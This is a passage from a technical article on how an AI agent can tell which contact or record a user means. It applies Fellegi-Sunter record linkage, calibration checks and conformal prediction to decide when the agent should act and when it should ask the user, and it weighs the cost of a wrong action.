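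$$p_i = \frac{(q/n)\,L_i}{(1-q) + (q/n)\sum_k L_k} = \frac{L_i}{n(1-q)/q + \sum_k L_k}.$$

The second form is easier to use. Each contact has a score of $L_i$, "none of these" has a score of $n(1-q)/q$, and the probability of each option is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

Suppose the user has 300 contacts and $q$ is 0.95. The score for "none of these" is then $300 \times 0.05 / 0.95 = 15.8$. Chen's score is 2,280 and Kumar's is 10.6.

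None of the other 298 contacts is called Alex, so each gets a ratio of $0.05/0.99 = 0.0505$ for the name. Some of them work on the launch and some have been in touch this week, but on average these clues don't change their scores. If a tenth of them work on the launch, as $u$ implies, the average ratio for that clue is $0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times 0.222 = 1$. For recent contact it is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1$. Together the 298 contacts therefore score about $298 \times 0.0505 = 15.1$.

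For "email Alex", the agent drops the project clue. Chen's score falls to $95 \times 3 = 285$, and Kumar's rises to $95 \times 0.5 = 47.5$. The other two scores stay the same.

| | Score, "email Alex about the launch" | Probability | Score, "email Alex" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Chen | 2,280 | 0.982 | 285 | 0.784 |
| Alex Kumar | 10.6 | 0.005 | 47.5 | 0.131 |
| The other 298 contacts together | 15.1 | 0.006 | 15.1 | 0.041 |
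| None of these | 15.8 | 0.007 | 15.8 | 0.043 |
| Total | 2,321.4 | 1 | 363.3 | 1 |

The words "about the launch" reduce the chance that Chen is the wrong person from 22 percent to 2 percent. They also make Chen 216 times as likely as Kumar, up from 6 times.

The result also depends on $q$. If the user has just opened the account and its address book has only half of the people they write to, "none of these" scores 300 instead of 15.8. Chen's probability then falls to 0.88 for the longer request and 0.44 for the shorter one.

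Sadinle's method leads to the same formula. It fills in the labels of a whole file at once, and its score for "no match" depends on how many records it has already matched. With a single phrase to match, that score reduces to $n(1-q)/q$. Sadinle also considers a simpler prior under which "no match" always scores 1, and warns that it produces more false matches when few records have a true match. In the Alex example, this prior would cut the chance that the user meant someone outside the address book from 4.3 percent to 0.3 percent, with no evidence for the change. *Efficient and Scalable Bipartite Matching with Fast Beta Linkage (fabl)* (Kundinger, Reiter and Steorts, 2024) gives the labels independent priors and reports much greater speed with little loss of accuracy. An agent needs the speed less, but independent labels would let it score each phrase in a request separately.

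If Kumar, like Chen, had worked on the launch and written this week, each would have a match probability of 0.88 when scored alone, but just under 0.50 with the formula above.

However, scores can sum to one without being probabilities. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that resolves ambiguous commands by scoring each object on how well it fits the preceding action and how recently it had the user's attention. After an action involving books, for example, a lamp fits best because both are associated with reading. The agent scales each set of scores to sum to one across the candidates. On this scale, three objects that all fit badly would still have scores that sum to one, unless "none of these" also had a score.

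The equal starting probabilities are also a simplification, because most people write to a few contacts often and to the rest hardly ever. An agent could give frequent correspondents a starting probability above $q/n$, but it should then be careful about using recent contact as a clue, since frequent correspondents are also more likely to be recent ones.

### How many people the user could plausibly mean

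A set of 300 probabilities is awkward to work with. Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, summarise such a set in two numbers, which they use to choose records for human review. The first is *matchability*, the probability that any of the candidates is right. If $p_0$ is the probability of "none of these", matchability is $1 - p_0$. The second is *conditional perplexity*, the effective number of plausible candidates if one of them is right. To find it, they rescale the candidates' probabilities to sum to one, compute the entropy $H$ (a measure of how spread out they are) and take its exponential:

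$$p_i^* = \frac{p_i}{1-p_0}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i^* \log p_i^*, \qquad \text{conditional perplexity} = e^{H}.$$

The logarithm is natural. Two equally likely candidates give a conditional perplexity of 2, and five give a perplexity of 5. If one candidate has nearly all the probability, the perplexity is close to 1.

Matchability and perplexity measure different kinds of doubt. When matchability is high and perplexity is 2, the user almost certainly means one of two known people, and the agent needs to find out which. When matchability is low, asking the user to choose between the candidates may not help, because the right person is probably not among them.

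Across all 300 contacts, matchability is 0.993 for "email Alex about the launch" and 0.957 for "email Alex". Conditional perplexity is 1.1 for the first request and 2.2 for the second. The 2.2 is misleading because it is higher than the 2 that an even split between two people would give, even though Chen alone has 82 percent of the rescaled probability. The 298 other contacts are each very unlikely, but together they raise the perplexity, which is only 1.5 when computed over the two Alexes. An agent should therefore compute perplexity over a short list and also check the top candidate's probability.

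Duplicates can make a reference look more ambiguous than it is. Lam and colleagues tested their measures by looking for duplicates in a file of 50,000 historical records. One group of records had an average matchability of 0.94 and a perplexity of 5.1. They took this to mean that each record almost certainly had a match but that several candidates were plausible. Their figures imply that nearly half of the 478,307 candidate pairs were true matches, or about nine for each record, so many of the plausible candidates must have been duplicate records of the right person. If Chen has a work entry and a private entry in the address book, the agent should add up their probabilities before deciding whether it knows who the user meant, though it may still have to find out which address to use.

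### When clues repeat one another

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are *conditionally independent*, which means that among true matches, whether one clue agrees doesn't affect how likely another is to agree, and the same holds among non-matches. The clues can still be related overall, because they all tend to agree when the record is the right one.

The Alex example probably breaks this rule, because people working on a launch write to each other often in the weeks before it. Suppose 60 percent of the launch team had been in touch with the user in the past week, and this share was the same for people the user meant and people the user didn't. For anyone on the team, the ratio for recent contact would then be 1 instead of 3. Chen's score would be $95 \times 8 = 760$, and his probability 0.949. The calculation that assumed independence gave 0.982 because it counted nearly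 the same fact twice, so it put the chance of a wrong choice at 1.8 percent instead of 5.1 percent.

Winkler reports that in census data the dependence between fields was moderate among matches but dramatic among non-matches. A husband and wife, or a brother and sister, in the same household share a house number, street and telephone number. A rule that treats these as three independent clues would wrongly count them as strong evidence that the two are one person. An agent that reads a calendar, a mail thread and a chat channel about the same meeting could make a similar mistake by treating them as independent.

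Dependence between fields can also make a score too low. For the 1992 Census of Agriculture, the Census Bureau gave pairs that agreed on both surname and first name more weight than they would get if the two fields were treated as independent. That makes sense for farms, where relatives share a surname but usually have different first names.

How much this matters depends on how well the clues distinguish people. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would be robust to departures from independence if the files held enough identifying information, though they warned that the weights would no longer be meaningful as probabilities. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, describes a 2019 comparison that supports them. Modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people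 well. A first name and a topic distinguish people poorly, so a request that contains them is like the first case. An agent also needs meaningful probabilities, because Chen can rank first and still be too unlikely a match for the agent to write to him.

The simplest remedy is to treat overlapping clues as one. The agent can use one ratio for each of the four combinations of project and recent contact, such as "on the launch team and in touch this week", instead of separate ratios for the two clues. This needs more data because the agent has to estimate how common each combination is.

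### Where the values of m and u come from

Linkers rarely have a large set of pairs whose true status they know, so they often estimate $m$ and $u$ from the unlabelled files. If $p$ is the share of pairs that are matches, a pattern of agreement $\gamma$ occurs with probability

$$P(\gamma) = p\,P(\gamma \mid \text{match}) + (1-p)\,P(\gamma \mid \text{non-match}).$$

We can count the left side directly. Under conditional independence, the right side depends only on $p$ and each field's $m$ and $u$. Three fields give seven unknowns, which Fellegi and Sunter solved for with seven equations.

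Later linkers mostly use *expectation maximisation*, which starts with rough guesses for $p$ and for every $m$ and $u$, then repeats two steps until the values stop changing. The first step uses the current values to compute the probability that each pair is a match. The second step treats those probabilities as fractional labels, so a pair with a probability of 0.9 counts as nine tenths of a match and one tenth of a non-match. The new $m$ for a field is the share of matches, counted this way, in which the field agrees, and the new $u$ is the same share among the non-matches. The new $p$ is the average probability across all pairs.

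The two groups the method finds may not be matches and non-matches. Sadinle points out that it will find two groups even if the files have nobody in common. Winkler found that, with names and addresses, it tends to separate pairs by whether they share an address, which puts husbands and wives among the matches. Adding a third group, for different people at the same address, gave a better fit.

This method is poorly suited to a single user's address book. Sadinle lists conditions under which it had worked well at the Census Bureau. Two of them are that more than 5 percent of the pairs should be matches and that some fields should be redundant, to make up for errors in others. When an agent compares one phrase with 300 contacts, at most one of the 300 pairs is a match, and there may be no second field to make up for an error in the first.

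The agent can get most of what it needs by counting. Nearly all contacts are non-matches for any given request, so $u$ is close to the share of all contacts who fit the clue. If 30 of 300 contacts work on the launch, $u$ is about 0.1. Winkler describes record linkers using the same approximation. To estimate $m$, the agent needs past requests where the user has confirmed who they meant. If that person was on the named project in 80 of 100 such requests, $m$ is about 0.8, give or take 0.08.

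Few users will have 100 confirmed requests of one kind. Fellegi and Sunter allow weights from one linkage to be reused in another if the populations are the same and the records are made in the same way. An operator might therefore estimate $m$ from many users' pooled data but count $u$ separately in each address book. This would work less well for a user with unusual habits, such as one who never saves surnames.

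### A language model as the scorer

Fixed clues help little when the request contains nothing to compare with a field. *SPIEval* (2026), a study of language models as phone assistants, includes the request "Save my manager's contact information". The assistant has to work out who the manager is from information scattered across the phone before it can look up a number. A language model can read the messages and calendar entries that reveal this, even if nobody has defined a clue called "manager".

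Scoring can also use past conversations. *TextOnly* (2025) describes a smartphone tool that gives a language model the user's message, a list of contacts and the chat history with each, and asks it to rank the five most likely recipients. In the paper's example, the user recently asked Bob where to buy a phone. Bob is then a good guess if the next message is about phones, even though his contact entry doesn't mention them.

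Dasanaike measured how much such knowledge adds to record matching. His program, EnsembleLink, draws up a short list of candidates for each record, then ranks them by combining two measures of spelling similarity with scores from pretrained language models, some of which read the record and the candidate together. He compared it with fastLink and Splink, two widely used programs based on the Fellegi-Sunter model. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of links that are correct with the share of true matches found.

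| Task | EnsembleLink | fastLink | Splink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who had moved, by name and birth year | 97.5 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| Names in six languages, to their English forms | 75.9 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Occupations in the 1940 census, to standard titles | 53.9 | 26.2 | 26.2 |

On clean voter records, language models added almost nothing. They helped when a match required knowledge of the world, such as linking a census taker's "minister" to the standard title "clergymen". On altered voter records, only EnsembleLink could link people whose first and last names were swapped. However, fastLink and Splink beat it by four to six points on nicknames, so a language model's knowledge that Bob is a nickname for Robert does not guarantee better linkage.

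EnsembleLink was less good at leaving a name unlinked when nobody fitted. When Dasanaike removed the English counterparts of a fifth of the foreign names, EnsembleLink linked 33.6 percent of those names to someone else, while the older programs linked 88 percent. Among voters with no counterpart, EnsembleLink linked 6.5 percent and fastLink 1.8 percent. He had chosen each program's cutoff to give the best F1 score, and a stricter cutoff would produce fewer false links but miss more matches. Even so, a scorer that is good at finding the best candidate may be poor at rejecting that candidate when it is wrong.

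All these tasks involve matching one record with another. They show that language models can handle paraphrase and translation, but they don't show how well the models would use a week of email to work out which of two Alexes a user meant.

An agent that uses a language model for matching loses the explicit $m$ and $u$. *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026) defines matching with a language model as a yes-or-no answer about a pair of records. A model asked about Chen and then about Kumar could say yes to both. *CaRL-EM* (2026) also uses a prompt that lists all the candidates and asks for the best one or "NONE". This is much closer to the agent's question, but the reply would be "Chen" whether his probability was 0.98 or 0.78. It also wouldn't show which clue decided the choice, or whether the model had counted one fact twice.

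Some matchers return a score, but it may not be a probability. EnsembleLink's score ranks candidates, and Dasanaike could convert it into a probability only with a sample of labelled matches. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) found that a smaller language model trained for matching gave nearly every pair a score close to 0 or 1, even on datasets where it made many mistakes. Such scores need checking against outcomes before an agent relies on them.

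The two approaches can be used together. *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a system called BoostER that starts with match probabilities, has a language model check selected pairs and then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. An agent could likewise treat the model's answer as a clue with its own ratio. If the model accepts 90 percent of the contacts users meant and 5 percent of other contacts, its acceptance has a ratio of 18. The model's input probably already included the name, the project and the recent messages, so this ratio should replace the ratios for those clues. Multiplying them together would count the same evidence twice.

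Alternatively, the model can judge individual clues, and the formula can combine the results. The model might read Chen's recent messages and decide only whether they concern the launch, even if Chen calls it "the big release day". The agent would then look up the ratio for that clue, and an operator could see afterwards why it preferred Chen.

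## Checking that the confidence is calibrated

For "email Alex about the launch", Alex Chen had a referent probability of 0.982. Suppose an operator lets the agent act on any candidate with a score of at least 0.98, expecting no more than 2 wrong-entity actions in every 100. If choices with a score of 0.98 are right only 90 percent of the time, 1,000 of them will include 100 wrong-entity actions instead of 20. The operator can't detect the 80 extra mistakes from the scores alone.

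Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the choices are right, so nine in ten choices given 90 percent confidence should be right. Without calibration, a confidence threshold doesn't control the error rate, and a stricter threshold may barely reduce errors. In *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques*, Belin found this in data from a 1986 test census of Los Angeles. He compared the false match rate requested by the operator of the Census Bureau's linkage program with the share of declared links that were false.

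| Rate requested | Rate observed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 0.01% | 3.7% |
| 0.001% | 2.2% |
| 0.0001% | 0.7% |
| 0.000001% | 0.7% |

The two columns may not measure quite the same thing, because Fellegi and Sunter's $\mu$ is a share of non-matches and the observed rate is a share of links. But that difference can't explain why cutting the requested rate fiftyfold, from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, lowered the observed rate by only a fifth. Belin points to the program's assumption that the fields are independent.

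### Reliability tables

To check calibration, an operator needs past requests where the user confirmed who they meant. A *reliability table* groups the agent's choices by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its choices that were right. The figures below are invented.

| Score | Choices | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
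| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

Researchers often reduce such a table to one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It is the average gap, weighted by the number of choices in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|.$$

Here it is $0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.06 + 0.7 \times 0.07 = 0.063$.

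An agent can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be badly overconfident on ambiguous requests. Suppose it gives 1,000 choices a score of 0.90 and gets 900 of them right, so its ECE is zero. In 800 of the requests only one contact was plausible, and the agent got 784 right, or 98 percent. In the other 200 there were two or more plausible contacts, and it got 116 right, or 58 percent. The score of 0.90 was too low for the first group and far too high for the second, which accounts for 84 of the 100 mistakes.

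*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect when agents' confidence was measured at several points in tasks of up to 50 steps. Pooling the measurements hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

An operator should therefore keep one table for requests with a single plausible candidate and another for requests with several. In each table, it takes about 150 checked choices without a mistake to show with reasonable confidence that the error rate is below 2 percent. An agent that is wrong 2 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of getting 149 choices in a row right, because $0.98^{149} \approx 0.05$. A single user may not make that many ambiguous requests in a year.

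Good calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time could give every choice a score of 0.90 and be perfectly calibrated, but the score would not help it decide when to ask. The AUROC measures how well a score separates right choices from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right choice has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

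### Estimated and checked error rates

Checking pairs of records by hand is expensive, so people who link records often estimate error rates from the model that produced the scores. *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model* (Block, 2018) describes such a method at Elections Canada, which maintains the country's register of federal voters. The agency's original software compared match weights with thresholds that had no meaning outside the linkage process. Block proposed instead accepting a pair if the probability of a non-match is below one tolerance, and rejecting it if the probability of a match is below another.

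The probability comes from how often dates of birth agree by chance. Suppose 10,000 pairs agree on name but not on address, and 50 of these also agree on date of birth. For a typical date, one unrelated voter in 10,000 shares it, so about one of the 50 pairs is a coincidence and 49 are matches. Each of the 50 then has a match probability of about 0.98. In general, if dates of birth agree for a share $p$ of matches, a share $q$ of non-matches and a share $r$ of all the pairs under consideration, then

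$$P(\text{match} \mid \text{dates agree}) = \frac{p\,(r-q)}{r\,(p-q)}.$$

Elections Canada estimated $p$ as 98.77 percent from a sample of 49,000 records, and Block found $q$ by counting dates in the register.

Block estimates the number of false matches by adding up the probability of a non-match over all accepted pairs. For 1,000 pairs, each with a match probability of 0.98, the estimate is 20. It would still be 20 if 100 of the pairs were wrong, because it uses the same probabilities as the decisions. Those probabilities could be too high. For example, first names go in and out of fashion, so strangers with the same first name may be more likely than other strangers to share a date of birth. If they were five times as likely, about five of the 50 pairs above would be coincidences and the true match probability would be 0.90. Block planned to compare the estimates with those from other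 methods once the procedure was in use.

Adding up a record-linkage model's probabilities that each link is false tends to understate the number of false links, because the model often overstates the probability of a match. *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and van de Wiel, 2025) cites several studies that found this, and proposes planting invented records in one of the files. Any link to an invented record must be false, and the number of such links indicates how many of the other links are false too.

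An operator could estimate how often an agent picks the wrong contact by adding invented contacts to a copy of an address book. Suppose the operator adds 30 invented contacts to 300 real ones and replays 1,000 past requests. If the agent picks an invented contact four times, it has probably picked a wrong real contact about 40 times, because there are ten times as many real contacts. The operator doesn't need to know whom each user meant, but the invented contacts must be as easy to confuse with the right one as real contacts are. Randomly generated contacts may be harder to confuse, since real colleagues share projects, meetings and mail threads.

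Without confirmed answers, error rates are hardest to estimate for the most doubtful cases. In *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates*, Winkler (2007) treated pairs of census records with very high scores as matches and those with very low scores as non-matches, then used them to estimate the rest. The estimates were reasonably accurate for most of the files. But among pairs with scores in between, true matches made up about 14 percent in two sets of files and 37 percent in a third. Winkler notes that such proportions would be difficult to determine without labelled pairs, whose true status is known. He concludes that estimating error rates in general is probably impossible without labelled pairs and exceptionally difficult even with them.

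### Borrowing labels from another city

Belin's remedy was to use labelled pairs from an earlier linkage. He observed that true matches and false matches each have their own distribution of weights, and that these distributions had similar shapes in different cities. His method takes the shapes from a city where clerks have already checked the pairs. It then finds the mixture of the two distributions that best fits the unlabelled weights in the new city. If $b$ is the share of false matches in this mixture, and $F(c)$ and $T(c)$ are the shares of false and true matches with weights above a cutoff $c$, the estimated false match rate is

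$$\frac{b\,F(c)}{b\,F(c) + (1-b)\,T(c)}.$$

Belin used data from Los Angeles to predict error rates in St Louis, and vice versa. At a cutoff that linked 73.5 percent of the records, the predicted error rate for St Louis was 2.0 percent and the observed rate was 1.9 percent. For Los Angeles, the predicted rate was 3.3 percent and the observed rate was 0.8 percent. The Los Angeles prediction was poor, but at least it overstated the risk, whereas the original program had understated it.

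*A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage* (Belin and Rubin, 1995) developed this into a full procedure that also estimates the uncertainty in its own estimates. The procedure performed well on census data. In simulations that violated its assumptions, it slightly overstated false-match rates on average.

The method did not work everywhere. *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System* (Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas, 2014) tested its own version on the system the Census Bureau uses to link people across files. To get labelled pairs without clerks, the researchers took records with a verified Social Security number, removed the number, and had the system find the person from name, address and date of birth. If it found someone with a different number, the match was false.

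| File and type of search | Modelled false match rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare, by address | 2.22% | 0.004% |
| Medicare, by name | 2.23% | 0.26% |
| Indian Health Service, by name | 0.27% | 0.71% |
| Commercial data, by name | 2.55% | 4.18% |
| Commercial data, by date of birth | 1.67% | 6.60% |

Layne and colleagues made eleven comparisons, and the model's estimates were too high in five and too low in six. The model assumes that the weights follow a bell curve after a suitable transformation, but most of the true matches had nearly the same weight, so no transformation could produce a bell curve. The researchers concluded that the method did not suit their data.

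Their method of getting labels is more useful to an agent than their model. When a user writes "email Alex Chen", the surname shows which Alex they mean. An operator can delete the surname from a copy of the request, have the agent score "email Alex", and check whether it still picks Chen. This produces many labelled cases with little work. They are not a random sample, though, because people may add a surname precisely when they expect confusion. The operator should therefore also include requests that users clarified later.

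### Confidence from a language model

If a language model picks the referent, an operator can get a confidence score by asking the model to state a probability, by reading its *token probability* (the probability it assigns to the words of its answer) if the provider makes this available, or by running the same request several times and counting how often the answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating stated confidence and token probability as interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and not the other.

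Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better, partly because they measure the two differently. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of factual questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

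| Measure | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after a prompt that also asks for confidence | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The longer prompt raised the average token probability of the same answers from 0.149 to 0.732. The scores had been too low in most combinations and became too high in all of them, so the average calibration error hardly changed. Counting only clear differences, the measure with the higher AUROC switched from stated confidence to token probability in 8 of the 20 combinations. An operator therefore has to check the score with the exact prompt the agent will use, and again whenever that prompt changes.

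Some models also state nearly the same confidence every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were right. Reasoning models may also do badly. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that in models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers, stated confidence was usually less accurate than token probabilities.

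Agreement across samples does not solve the problem either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined agreement with stated confidence by taking the most common answer and averaging the confidence of the samples that gave it. The calibration error was 0.18 on questions like those used in training and 0.31 on other kinds of questions. Extra training reduced these errors to 0.10 and 0.18, but the error was still nearly twice as large on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones.

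*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared uncertainty scores on ambiguous questions with scores on questions that the model had answered wrongly. The scores showed less uncertainty on the ambiguous questions, because models tended to settle on one reading and answer with apparent confidence. Stated confidence detected the ambiguity better in some models. If a model choosing between two Alexes answers "Chen" in ten runs out of ten, it may only be picking the first Alex on the list every time. An operator can test for this by reversing the list.

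With enough labelled choices, the operator can replace each score with the share of past choices at that score that were right. In the example at the start, a raw score of 0.98 would become 0.90. This makes the scores match actual accuracy but cannot improve how they rank choices, so a score with an AUROC near 0.5 remains useless for telling right choices from wrong ones.

Most of these figures come from small open models answering factual questions. They show that confidence scores need checking, but they don't measure how well the strongest current models would judge which contact a user meant.

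### Doubt about the request and doubt about the next step

An agent may be unsure which Alex the user means, which the user can settle with a one-word answer. Or it may know that the user means Alex Chen but be unsure whether to attach the launch document or send a link, in which case it might do better to check the file's size than to ask. If the agent reports only one confidence figure, a low value doesn't show whether asking the user would help.

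Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested whether separating the two kinds of doubt leads to better questions. Matsnev prompted the agent to rate its *request uncertainty* at each step, then choose an action and give its confidence in that action. A request uncertainty of 0 meant that the request specified everything, 0.5 that the user probably had an unstated preference, and 1 that critical details were missing. If request uncertainty was 0.5 or more, the agent had to ask for clarification.

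Matsnev removed a detail from about half of the tasks in two existing test environments. In an online shop, he removed words such as "black" or "leather" from the product description. In a simulated household, he left out either the object or its destination, which produced requests such as "put a mug somewhere". If an agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full request and continued. He ran five models on 100 tasks in each environment and compared his prompt with two that asked for a single confidence figure, one of which also kept earlier figures in the agent's history.

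The table gives F1 scores for asking, averaged over the five models. Here F1 combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question.

| Method | Shop | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Single confidence figure | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Single figure, kept in history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The separate rating helped, but the F1 scores are still low. If half of all requests were incomplete, an agent that always asks would score about 0.67, because half of its questions would be needed and it would miss no incomplete request. The new method did no better than that in the household and did worse in the shop. It did ask more selectively, and in the household it decided correctly whether to ask in 68 percent of tasks on average, compared with 50 percent for always asking. In the shop it was right in only 49 percent.

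The extra rating also lowered average task success across the study's five environments, from 28.6 percent with the simplest prompt to 27.0 percent with the new one. For GPT-5.1 on simulated websites, success fell from 32.1 to 19.2 percent. Matsnev found that in failed runs the agent often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the action itself.

The ratings were not comparable between models. When Matsnev raised the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 in the household tasks, the share of incomplete requests on which GPT-5.1 asked a question fell from about 48 percent to about 4 percent. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp still asked on about 98 percent of them. An operator who switched models and kept the threshold would therefore get an agent that asked much more or much less often. The action confidence was also unreliable. GPT-5.1's exceeded its actual success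 rate with every method in every environment, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66.

These tasks lacked a detail, whereas a request to "email Alex" fits two specific records. The agent can therefore estimate the probability that the user meant each Alex, instead of giving the request a general rating. An operator can check these probabilities against what users meant.

### Asking when more than one option survives

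*Conformal prediction* turns a score into a short list that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, even if the score is badly calibrated. The 2023 paper *Robots that ask for help* introduced KnowNo, a robot planner that applies this method to a language model's options for the robot's next step. The robot acts if the list has one option and asks a person if it has several.

For an agent with an address book, the procedure has four steps.

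1. Collect $N$ past requests whose referent is known. For each, run the usual search and scoring, and record $s = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the score of the right option. That option may be "none of these".
2. Choose an error budget $\varepsilon$, the share of requests for which the short list may omit the right option.
3. Sort the recorded values from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, rounding up to a whole number. Call it $\hat q$.
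4. For a new request, keep every option with $1 - p \leq \hat q$. If one contact survives, act. If several options survive, or none does, ask.

Suppose $N$ is 199 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, so $k$ is 190. If the 190th value is 0.88, the agent keeps every option that scores at least 0.12. For "email Alex about the launch", it keeps only Chen, who scores 0.982, and writes to him. For "email Alex", Chen scores 0.784 and Kumar scores 0.131, so the agent keeps both and asks which one the user meant.

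The guarantee follows from counting. If the new request is like the 199 old ones, its value of $s$ is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all 200 values are sorted. The right option is kept whenever that place is among the first 190, which has a probability of $190/200$, or 95 percent. Ties can only raise the probability that it is kept.

This argument doesn't require $p$ to be a true probability. A poor score leads to more questions, not more mistakes. If the agent's top choice scored 0.98 on every past request but was right only 90 percent of the time, the right option scored 0.02 or less on one request in ten. With a budget of 5 percent, the cutoff would then fall to 0.02 or below, and the agent would have to ask whenever a second option reached it.

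Two later papers deal with complications that also affect an address book. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a model that reads images and text to judge a robot's possible actions. Several actions may be suitable, so the method scores the model on whether it includes all the suitable ones. An address book with two entries for Chen raises the same issue. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) applies conformal prediction to answers sampled from a language model, where the right answer may not be among the samples. It keeps questions with no right answer among the samples in the calibration set, because removing them would make the set easier than real use. An operator should likewise keep requests where the search missed what the user meant, with "none of these" as the right option.

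### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5 percent omission rate is a share of all requests. If the agent acts on 40 percent of requests and asks about the rest, and all the omissions are among those it acts on, 12.5 percent of its actions will be wrong. The 95 percent is also an average over clear and ambiguous requests. If four fifths of requests are clear and the short list contains the right option for 99 percent of them, it can omit the right option for 21 percent of the ambiguous ones and still reach 95 percent overall.

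The operator can calibrate separately for requests that match one contact and requests that match several, but each group needs its own labelled cases. A budget of 5 percent requires at least 19 cases in each group, and a budget of 1 percent requires at least 99. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $N$, so no cutoff exists and the agent has to ask every time.

When a request contains two references, the agent should allow a smaller chance of error for each. If it allows 5 percent for each, the chance of getting at least one wrong in "send Alex the latest launch document" could be as high as 10 percent. If the agent is right about the person 90 percent of the time and about the file 90 percent of the time, it could be right about both anywhere from 80 to 90 percent of the time, depending on whether the mistakes occur together, so multiplying calibrated confidences is not enough to give the exact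 figure. Lin and colleagues likewise find that calibration at each step of a longer task does not imply calibration for the task as a whole.

Above all, the guarantee assumes that the calibration requests and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, future requests have to resemble the calibration set. They may stop resembling it when a third Alex joins the company, the user changes jobs or the operator installs a new model. The calibration set can also be unrepresentative from the start. If it contains only requests where the agent asked and the user answered, it omits every request where the agent was confident enough to act, including those where it was wrong. The operator therefore also needs confirmed answers for some of those requests, collected before launch and in later audits.

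## Pricing a wrong action and a question

An operator can use a calibrated score to estimate how often the agent will pick the wrong record, but not how much harm each mistake will do. One mistake in fifty may be acceptable when the agent opens contact entries, but not when it sends salary reviews. To choose between acting and asking, the agent needs estimates of the harm from acting on the wrong record and the burden of asking the user a question.

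### What a wrong action costs

Suppose the agent cancels the wrong Sophia Silva's flight. The user still holds a reservation they no longer want, and the deadline for a refund may pass before they find out. The other Sophia Silva loses her seat and may learn of it only at the airport. Someone then has to work out which record changed, restore it, carry out the original request and explain what happened. This can take much longer than the original task, and the repair may fail if the airline has already sold the seat.

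A misdirected email can also do harm that can't be undone. If Kumar receives a complaint about Chen's work, the user can apologise and ask him to delete it, but Kumar will still know what it said. The harm depends more on the content than on the tool, so the same mistake with a lunch invitation does almost no harm.

The third party's loss is the easiest to overlook when weighing a wrong action against a question. Every question inconveniences the user, while a stranger may suffer most of the harm from a mistake, so if designers tune a product to please users, it will tend to ask too little. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by not weighing the two at all. Their standard requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a second matching record is, unless it can act and tell the user of the doubt while the action can still be undone. They cite the Restatement of Agency, a summary of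 American law on people who act for others, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

A rule that ignores how much harm a mistake would do treats starring the wrong email as seriously as cancelling the wrong flight. Weighing that harm against the inconvenience of a question lets the agent act without asking when the harm would be tiny. This approach is easiest to defend when the user owns all the records and bears most of the loss. For strangers' records, as in the online shop, the stricter rule makes more sense, because the people who could be harmed never agreed to accept more risk in exchange for fewer questions.

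### Four levels of risk

Suresh Babu and Indukuri give each tool $t$ a risk weight $r(t)$. An action on the wrong entity counts as $r(t)$ instead of 1, and the average over all runs is the risk-weighted error rate. They sort actions into four levels, which the table illustrates using the example of the user with two Alexes.

| Level | Actions | Example of a mistake | Why the price differs |
|---|---|---|---|
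| Low | Read, retrieve | Opening Kumar's file instead of Chen's | Nothing changes, and the agent can open the other file |
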